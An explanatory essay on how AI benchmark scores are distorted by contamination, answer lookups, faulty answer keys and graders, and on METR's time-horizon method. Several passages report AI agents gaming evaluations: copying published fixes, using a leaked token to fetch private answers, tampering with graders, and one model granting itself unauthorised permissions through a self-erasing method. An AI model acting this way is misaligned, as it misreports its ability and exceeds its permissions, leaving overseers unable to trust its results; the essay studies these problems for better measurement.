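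Some of the gain from related training is real learning. After training on equivalents of MBPP exercises, Olmo 3 also improved on HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks, from 55% to 67%. Training on exact copies of MBPP questions produced no such improvement. A developer can fairly report that a model trained on exercises got better at similar exercises, but presenting the gain as an improvement in programming generally would be an overclaim. The MuSR gains did not carry over to a second set of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that set throughout, so it was a poor test of whether they could.

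### Looking up the answer

Agents can often look up the answers to coding benchmarks, because a human programmer has already published a fix for each bug. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing that older, increasingly contaminated test with SWE-bench Pro. But SWE-bench Pro also uses public code, and agents soon found the fixes.

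Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit in which Cursor used a model to review the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it nearly word for word. In another 9%, it found the fix in the repository's saved history. Of its successful attempts, 63% used a retrieved fix.

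Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a drop of 14.1 percentage points, or about 16% of the original score. Geeky Gadgets, a technology site, reported a "14% drop" without saying what the percentage referred to.

Opus 4.8 looked up far more answers than it needed. It successfully looked up answers on about 55% of all tasks, but blocking lookups lowered its score by only 14 points. If the block affected only those tasks, the model could solve about three quarters of them without help. Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have put its score near 32%, a much larger error than the one Cursor was correcting. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an unnamed frontier model. That model copied fixes from GitHub, a site that hosts code,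 on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them without access to the site.

Cursor's correction may go slightly too far, because blocking the internet also removes documentation that programmers use. Jain adds that the size of the drop in scores depends on the prompt, and that Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a fix that removes later code history.

Lookups can also distort progress, as Jain's results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, show.

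| Model and effort setting | Standard test (%) | History and internet closed off (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |

On the standard test, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points. Closing the leaks cut that lead to 6.0 points, removing about three fifths of the apparent progress. Cursor has a reason to publicise Claude's lookups because it sells Composer, which competes with Claude. But Cursor also reported that Composer's own score on SWE-bench Pro fell by 20.7 points, more than Claude's did.

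Dan and colleagues soon closed the same leaks and also repaired or removed faulty tasks. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, while the previous best score with those leaks closed was 73%. Opus 5 may still have memorised some of the fixes, which were public before its training, and blocking the internet during a test cannot prevent that.

Medical benchmarks have leaked online too, because exam-preparation sites and forums repeat their questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded what an agent read while it answered six sets of medical questions. They report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 points, but the 4-point gap comes from a set of only 149 questions and could easily be chance.

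Their results on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, are better evidence because that set is much larger. Web search raised the agent's score there from 72.5% to 87.3%. The agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 97% of those right. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a score of about 84% without the leaks. If the leaked questions were no easier than the rest, leaked answers would explain about 3 of the 15 points, and most of the gain would come from ordinary research.

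### Detecting leaks

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies leaks by the safeguard each one gets past. This is practical because a method that catches copied questions may not catch paraphrases or looked-up answers.

Developers can search their training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used web searches to run a similar check without access to the training data, and found that between 1% and 47% of questions had leaked, depending on the benchmark. The leaks raised scores on ARC and HellaSwag but made little difference on MMLU, so the amount of overlap is a poor measure of how much a score is inflated. The measured overlap also varies with the matching method and its settings, as *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) shows. Searches for matching text miss paraphrases, and outsiders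 cannot search private data.

A tester who can't see a model's training data can check whether the model predicts a passage suspiciously well. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) tested several methods of this kind on models with known training data, and the methods did about as well as random guessing.

Some benchmark makers put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then filter out any document that contains it. A model that can complete the string has probably trained on a marked document. But if someone copies only the questions to a forum, the copy lacks the marker. A model that cannot complete the string may still have trained on the questions without memorizing the marker.

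The best evidence that an agent looked up answers is the record of what it did. Wang and colleagues used a language model to find leaked answers in these records. On one set of questions that people had also checked, it found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. Testers can use odd patterns of scores to decide when to investigate. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped over a weekend to about 64%, enough to lead the public ranking. The model had not improved similarly on other benchmarks, so the company's engineers investigated and found that it was reading the fixes in the code history.

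### Rewritten, newer and private questions

A tester can also rewrite the questions and see whether the score falls. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the code in SWE-bench Verified by renaming and reordering files and functions and rewriting some passages, without changing what the programs did. They also reworded the bug descriptions. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Rewording the descriptions alone had almost no effect, so a tester who did only that would have missed nearly all of the fall.

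Rewriting can make a task harder even for a model that has never seen it. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the disguise left that model's score unchanged at 17.3%. This suggests that the disguise added little difficulty, but the model solved only 19 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Scores on the older tasks may also have fallen partly because the disguise kept models from using helpful knowledge. In one task from Django, a widely used tool for building websites, an agent took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the disguised ones, and submitted the same fix both times. A human developer who knows Django would also work faster with the familiar names, and a model's knowledge of Django benefits customers who use it.

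In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted and garbled parts of test questions to see whether models' scores would rise, on the theory that fragments can trigger a memory of the original. Scores rose for several models, but the study used only 100 multiple-choice questions, so a rise of a few points could be due to chance.

A model cannot have trained on exact copies of questions written after its training data ends. But it may have seen equivalent questions, and an agent can look up the answers once someone posts them. The new questions also have to be as hard as the old ones, or a lower score may only mean that the new test is harder.

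Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. People shown four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k was probably no harder.

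Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, but the leading models of the time lost little. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models had probably learned to solve such problems, whether or not they had seen GSM8k in training. For those models, p in the formula was already close to r, so a leak could add almost nothing to their scores. Even the models that lost ground had real ability. For example, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. But comparing the two scores could not reveal the effect that Spiesberger and colleagues later measured, because practice on equivalent problems would raise both.

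Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, but to test commercial models they had to send the questions to the companies' servers. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back some extra problems in case they did. Agents create a newer risk. While developing *SlackBench* (2026), a test of agents on shared software projects, researchers gave the agents a password-like token that also opened the private repository containing the reference answers. In a few cases, the agents retrieved the answers.

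## Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

Even if a model has never seen the test questions, a grader can inflate its score by accepting bad work or lower it by rejecting good work. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* sorts the causes of these errors into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faults in the grading itself, such as a program that accepts "4" but marks "$4.00" wrong. Finding these faults by hand takes a lot of work, because MMLU alone has over 14,000 questions and grading faults often show up only when someone reads the models' answers as well as the questions.

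### Correcting for grader error

Suppose a model truly solves a share p of the tasks. Call the share of good answers that the grader accepts Se, and the share of bad answers that it rejects Sp. (The letters stand for sensitivity and specificity, terms from medical testing.) The pass rate that the tester observes is then

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The first part is good answers that the grader accepts, and the second is bad answers that get through. Solving for p gives

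p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

If a model scores 60%, and the grader accepts 95% of good answers but rejects only 70% of bad ones, then the model really solved p = 0.30/0.65, or about 46%, of the tasks. Grader error adds nearly 14 points to the score. A strict grader can lower the score instead. If it accepts 70% of good answers and rejects 98% of bad ones, a model that scores 60% really solved about 85% of the tasks.

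Grader error also distorts measured progress, even if the grader never changes. If a lenient grader gives 30% to a model that solves nothing and 95% to a perfect model, the whole range of ability fits into 65 points, and a true gain of 10 points shows up as a gain of 6.5.

The correction works only if Se and Sp are right for the model being tested. Suppose two models both pass 60% of their tasks, but the grader rejects 60% of the first model's bad answers and 80% of the second's. Their true success rates are about 36% and 53%. A tester who used the average of 70% for both would calculate 46% for each. Differences like this are likely because some models make subtler mistakes than others. A developer that trains a model against automatic tests may also teach it to write incorrect code that passes such tests.

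### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, paired bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects with human-written fixes. A model sees the report and the code but not the tests. Its fix must pass tests that failed before the human fix, without breaking anything that already worked. OpenAI found that this set-up could reject good fixes. Some tests were too specific, some reports could reasonably be read in several ways, and some tests failed because of how the tester's computer was configured. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

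In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they checked for things not requested in the problem description, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

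One problem comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests look for a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. Another problem comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The human programmer fixed three bugs at once and the tests cover all three, but the bug report describes only one.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a strong model often failed them, so they are not a random sample. The 82 flawed ones are 16.4% of the full 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* instead applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

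Some papers have also misread the direction of the error. The tests rejected correct solutions, so they made models look worse than they were. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead describes them as tests that incorrect solutions could pass. *Why machines will still not rule the world* mentions that the tests rejected correct solutions, but still counts the audit as evidence against AI capability.

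The other half of OpenAI's statement, on contamination, gives the sceptics a better argument. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems.

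Flawed tests and contamination make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the problem doesn't state, a model that remembers the name passes while an equally good programmer fails, so the flawed problems partly measure exposure to the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and switched to SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI's examples include its own model, and anyone can check the tests it quotes against the bug reports.

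### What maintainers would accept

OpenAI chose its problems from those that o3 often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict and a poor way to find tests that are too lenient. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at work that had passed. Its researchers asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. ("PR" is short for pull request, a proposed change to a project's code.)

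Maintainers also make grading errors and sometimes reject good work. According to LeadDev, a site for software managers, METR therefore had them review, blind, a mix of AI changes and human-written changes that the projects had already found good enough. METR then adjusted the AI results for how often maintainers accepted the human changes. Suppose they accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The AI figure alone would suggest that 65% of those AI changes were unacceptable, but they would have been accepted half as often as the human changes. METR's estimate of roughly half already includes this adjustment.

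A summary on daily.dev, under the same title as METR's note, puts the average merge rate 24 points below the automatic score. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the actual problem. A change that leaves the bug in place is a false pass by any standard. Messy code that works should pass if the benchmark measures whether a model can fix bugs, but not if it measures whether a model can do a maintainer's job unaided. Estimating Se and Sp therefore requires first deciding what counts as a good answer.

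METR does not present the result as a limit on what the agents could do. Human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments, but the agents had one attempt, and some rejected changes may have needed only small repairs. The agents also date from mid-2024 to mid- or late 2025, so applying "half" to current models would require a new review. METR also found some evidence, though weaker, that quality as judged by maintainers was improving more slowly than benchmark scores.

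Offsetting METR's false passes against OpenAI's false failures would not give a valid corrected score for SWE-bench Verified, because the two teams studied different models and held the code to different standards.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

On FrontierMath, a model submits a definite answer, often a whole number, and a program checks it. Wrong answers therefore seldom pass, but a correct answer fails if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

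The first corrections were small. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed one grader fault and one faulty question in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It also fixed a public sample question whose wording didn't match what its author meant to ask. Several models had been correctly answering the question as written.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked them, Epoch released a second version of the benchmark on June 12 that addressed errors in 42% of the original problems, six times its first estimate of about 7%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

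Scores rose sharply after the correction. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists the same model at 82% and 59% on the second version.

The grader-error formula can show whether the errors are enough to explain this. If the model lost a mark on every flawed problem and the grader made no other mistakes, then Sp is 1, Se is the share of sound problems, and the formula simplifies to p = q/Se.

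| Part of FrontierMath | Flawed problems | GPT-5.4 Pro, first version (%) | Predicted from the formula (%) | GPT-5.4 Pro, second version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 128 of 300 | 50 | 87 | 82 |
| Tier 4 | 19 of 50 | 38 | 61 | 59 |

The predictions are close to the new scores, so the errors can account for the whole rise. This does not prove that they do, because test settings may also have changed and some of the flawed problems may have been harder than the rest. Still, the original 50% score probably understated GPT-5.4 Pro's ability on these problems by about 30 points.

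Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) points out that model rankings stayed similar because every model had faced the same bad questions. Estimates of progress are easier to get wrong. The same newsletter gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. Comparing that with GPT-5.4 Pro's old score of 50% suggests a gain of 37 points, but the gap on the corrected problems is about 5 points.

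### When the model is right and the key is wrong

As models improve, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of their recorded failures. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong and the grader is otherwise perfect. If a model solves half of the problems, about 5% of its recorded failures are correct answers marked wrong. If it solves 98%, that share rises to about 71%. A tester who studies a very strong model's few failures may therefore be looking mostly at errors in the answer key.

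In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They first thought Astra had got several wrong, but when they checked with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each case. Its final score was 49 out of 50, and each wrong key would have lowered that score by 2 percentage points.

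The one remaining failure is on a problem about finding an equation that would produce a given curve. The solution depends on a loose reading of the wording, and no agent solved it. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to make sense of slightly imprecise data.

Rechecking only a model's failures can raise its score but never lower it, so testers should generally recheck some passes too. The risk of an undeserved pass is small here because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, and an agent that made a mistake would be unlikely to reach the expert's answer. With multiple-choice questions, a lucky guess or a shared misconception could easily match a wrong key.

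An automated check after the final runs also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, such as which of several standard definitions to use. The team changed the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had used. They warn that other ambiguities may remain.

### Language models as graders

Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so a simple grading program may fail to recognise a correct answer. A language model could translate each answer into standard notation and compare it with the key, but Chandra and colleagues decided that this would add another source of error. They rewrote the questions to have numerical answers instead. One question originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The rewritten version supplies the properties of the solid and asks for the rate at two particular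 masses.

This works for calculations but not for a research paper, where a person or a model has to judge the argument. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on whole physics projects, uses an AI reviewer to mark the work against a list of criteria. The paper lists "false grading" as one type of failure, in which the criteria and the agent's work are both right but the reviewer makes a mistake, often because it has not followed its instructions.

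*Why machines will still not rule the world* cites research in which AI judges favoured longer answers and were swayed by citations and formatting, whether or not the content was correct. Such a grader will accept more wrong answers from a model that writes long, well-formatted ones, so its specificity (Sp) differs between models. Applying the same correction to every model would not remove that advantage.

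### Benchmarks that an agent can cheat

Some grading errors are accidental, but an agent with access to a computer may also be able to cause them. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that they had built a program to attack eight widely used agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the program solved none of the tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistance, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer.

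Most of the weaknesses arose because the benchmarks did not keep the agent and the grader apart. Some graders ran in an environment that the agent could change, or relied on results that it could alter. Some benchmarks left the reference answers where the agent could access them. In May, Wang and colleagues at Berkeley extended the work to ten benchmarks and reported 219 separate flaws, with near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. Their program had only the information and actions that a model would have in an ordinary run, so a real agent could in principle do the same.

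A benchmark can be exploitable without the models on its leaderboard having exploited it. A vulnerable grader rejects almost none of the Berkeley program's bad answers, so Sp is close to 0, yet it may reject nearly all bad answers from a model that simply attempts the task. The study is strong evidence that these benchmarks were insecure, but it contains no estimate of how much of any published score came from cheating.

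Someone has to examine a model's runs to find out whether it cheated, and in several cases people have found that it did. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the code's version history. If it could have solved none of those problems itself, its true score would have been about 61%. METR found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed their graders in more than 30% of runs. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on certain tasks where the model could see the code that scored it. A high rate of cheating doesn't necessarily inflate the final score, because a tester who catches it can mark those runs as failures.

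Catching it may become harder. Buntz also describes a case Anthropic documented with Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model. When the model could not solve a task directly, it gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using a method that then erased itself.

### Auditing and isolating the grader

A tester can measure grader error by having experts re-mark a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures. If G is the share of passes that turn out to be good and H is the share of failures that turn out to be good, then

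p = q × G + (1 − q) × H

In the example with the lenient grader, experts would find that about 73% of the passes and 6% of the failures were good. The true success rate would be 0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.06, which is again about 46%. With samples of 100 passes and 100 failures, the re-marking would contribute a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. A tester who repeats this for each model doesn't have to assume that the grader treats all models alike. Both samples are necessary because an audit of failures alone can only raise the estimate, and an audit of passes alone can only lower it.

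Re-marking the final answers will miss an agent that copied a correct fix. Testers also need to read the transcripts of its runs and store them where the agent cannot edit them. Wang and colleagues at Berkeley warn that automatic cheating detectors are unreliable and can find cheating only after it has happened.

Isolating the grader prevents much of this cheating. The tester can keep reference answers off the agent's machine and run the grader elsewhere after the agent has finished, with a fresh copy of the tests. The Berkeley team published a 30-question checklist for benchmark designers, which includes attacking the benchmark before release. They also built a system that alternates between attacking a benchmark and repairing it. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, it cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of these, OSWorld and the web-browsing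 test WebArena, had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds.

Proofs and papers still need expert reviewers, and so does code if the question is whether a project would accept it. The reviewers should not know which system or person produced the work, and they should see some good human work under the same conditions, as METR's maintainers did. It also helps if they record their reasons for rejecting work. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, referees who asked for revisions in the second batch of First Proof noted whether the problem was the mathematics or inadequate citations. Readers who care only about the mathematics can then ignore the complaints about citations.

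Expert review does not guarantee a correct answer key either. Mathematicians had vetted the FrontierMath problems, and three engineers had checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet errors remained in both. As models become stronger, their answers offer an easy way to find problems that experts should recheck, such as those where a strong model repeatedly gives the same "wrong" answer.

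## From scores to ability and rates of progress

A tester with fresh questions, fair conditions and a correct answer key can find out how many questions a model gets right. The tester cannot tell from that number alone whether the model reasons well or could do a professional's job, a problem known as construct validity. Measuring progress over several years is harder still, because models soon answer nearly every question on one test correctly and researchers have to switch to another.

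### Evidence that a test is valid

Suppose a model scores 90% on a medical licensing exam and its developer concludes that it has the clinical skill of a doctor. The developer would need more evidence to meet the standards psychologists use to justify tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. The exam would have to cover the important parts of clinical work, including how to question a patient who leaves things out. Models with higher exam scores should do better on real cases. Their exam scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of clinical skill, and less with scores on tests of other things, such as general knowledge. Examiners can take some of this for granted with human candidates, who also train on hospital wards, but a model may have learned the answers without the clinical skill.

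In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark designers supply such evidence. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model and then 29 expert reviewers removed papers that did not introduce a new test of what language models can do, which left 445 benchmarks.

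Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions only from data that was easy to obtain. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the papers, and 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure.

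Reusing convenient questions can narrow what a test measures. Students take the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

These percentages describe what the papers report. A benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argue that it is, and any argument they do make can be wrong. The reviewers' judgments also varied. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

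Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, a generally valid measure of school mathematics. They have more doubts about using it to measure logical reasoning, because its designers never determined how much of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension.

### Reasoning, knowledge and format

If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models in much the same order, and a knowledge test should rank them somewhat differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, but dropped eight of the benchmarks because of formatting problems or because the scores barely differed. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another.

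Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. Some benchmarks seemed to measure something other than their intended subject. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy rankings matched those of reasoning tests better than those of other bias tests.

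Reasoning and knowledge could still be separate abilities. Developers usually improve both at once, so newer models tend to score higher on both. Similarly, older children tend to have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies, but shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability from their comparison. Even so, their result means that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence of reasoning in particular.

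One reason some models are better at nearly everything is that they are larger. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate size, ability and the quirks of individual tests, using 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. In simplified form, the model is

score = (weights × abilities) + test-specific error

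ability = (effect of size × log of parameter count) + remainder

The weights represent how much each test depends on each ability. The error term accounts for oddities such as a confusing prompt, so they do not count as ability.

A standard analysis of the same scores found one dominant factor, which rose with model size and accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Kearns's version added information about model size and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the "general ability" in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for size. But a version with the S-shape and no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of shape seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

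Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a set of questions left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the main alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single set of questions. The method is a sensible way to frame the problem, but there is little evidence yet that it measures ability better than the alternatives.

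### How METR calculates a time horizon

Even a valid test stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right. METR, the nonprofit that had maintainers review AI-written code, therefore rates tasks by how long they take humans, a scale that can cover models many years apart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method.

METR starts with a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To time them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. If METR has no successful attempt to use, its researchers estimate the time. A model then tries each task several times, and METR checks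 suspicious successes for cheating.

METR next fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes people, the model's chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the results. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 4 hours and β is 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks. A smaller β puts the two horizons further apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

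The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. A straight line then means a constant doubling time. In the 2025 paper, the doubling time was about seven months from 2019 onwards, with signs of faster growth since 2024.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

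### Claude Mythos Preview and the end of the suite

In May 2026 METR published an estimate that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and TokenFeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* counts only five of 228 tasks in the longest range. Suppose the horizon depended entirely on five 20-hour tasks, and β were 0.6, roughly the value that the two figures for Opus 4.6 imply. A model that solved three of the tasks would have a horizon of about 39 hours, and one that solved two would have a horizon of about 10 hours. METR also uses the shorter tasks, but a strong model passes most of them, which shows only that its horizon is longer than those tasks.

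Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that METR's existing human timings took several researcher-years and are still incomplete. The commenter adds that most work lasting more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained, so it is hard to turn into a fair test.

Near the upper end of the task suite, the time horizon estimate also depends heavily on the method of analysis. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6, then the leading model, in several ways.

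| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes surprisingly lowered its horizon. This is because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. The fall in the third row comes almost entirely from a handful of long machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is strong at that kind of work, so Barry suspects that the fall mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The last row is the least certain, because Barry could not rule out any correction from 0% to 60%. Most of the alternative estimates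 still fell within METR's very wide published interval.

### The dispute over the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the time-horizon benchmark. He objects partly because the tasks are unrealistic, since they involve no colleagues or competitors and few of them penalize a single mistake. METR itself rated the tasks for "messiness", and no model in the 2025 paper passed 30% of the messier half.

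Witkin thinks the human times are worse. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so a slow worker could earn more, although there were also bonuses for success and speed. The original study had 286 successful timings for 97 of its main tasks, or about three each. The people METR hired also lacked context. On problems from METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. Witkin adds that METR's intervals do not include any of this error in the human times.

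METR accepts much of this. It compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. Some errors go the other way. METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that METR measures AI against a fixed success rate, even though people also fail some of these tasks.

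Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. If every time were five times too long, every horizon would also be five times too long, but the doubling time would still be right. Witkin replies that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. If the times were accurate for one-minute tasks and five times too long for eight-hour ones, with the error growing steadily in between, a measured rise from one minute to eight hours (8.9 doublings) would really be a rise from one minute to 96 minutes (6.6 doublings). A measured doubling time of seven months would then mean a true one of about nine and a half months, which is still rapid exponential growth.

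In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, defends the trend on similar grounds, pointing out that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. But he considers the estimates of individual horizons imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also concedes that the times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

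Witkin is therefore right that a 16-hour time horizon does not mean AI can replace two days of an engineer's work. METR says the same, and adds that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. But the flaws Witkin lists are too small to explain the whole trend, in which horizons grew from seconds to hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

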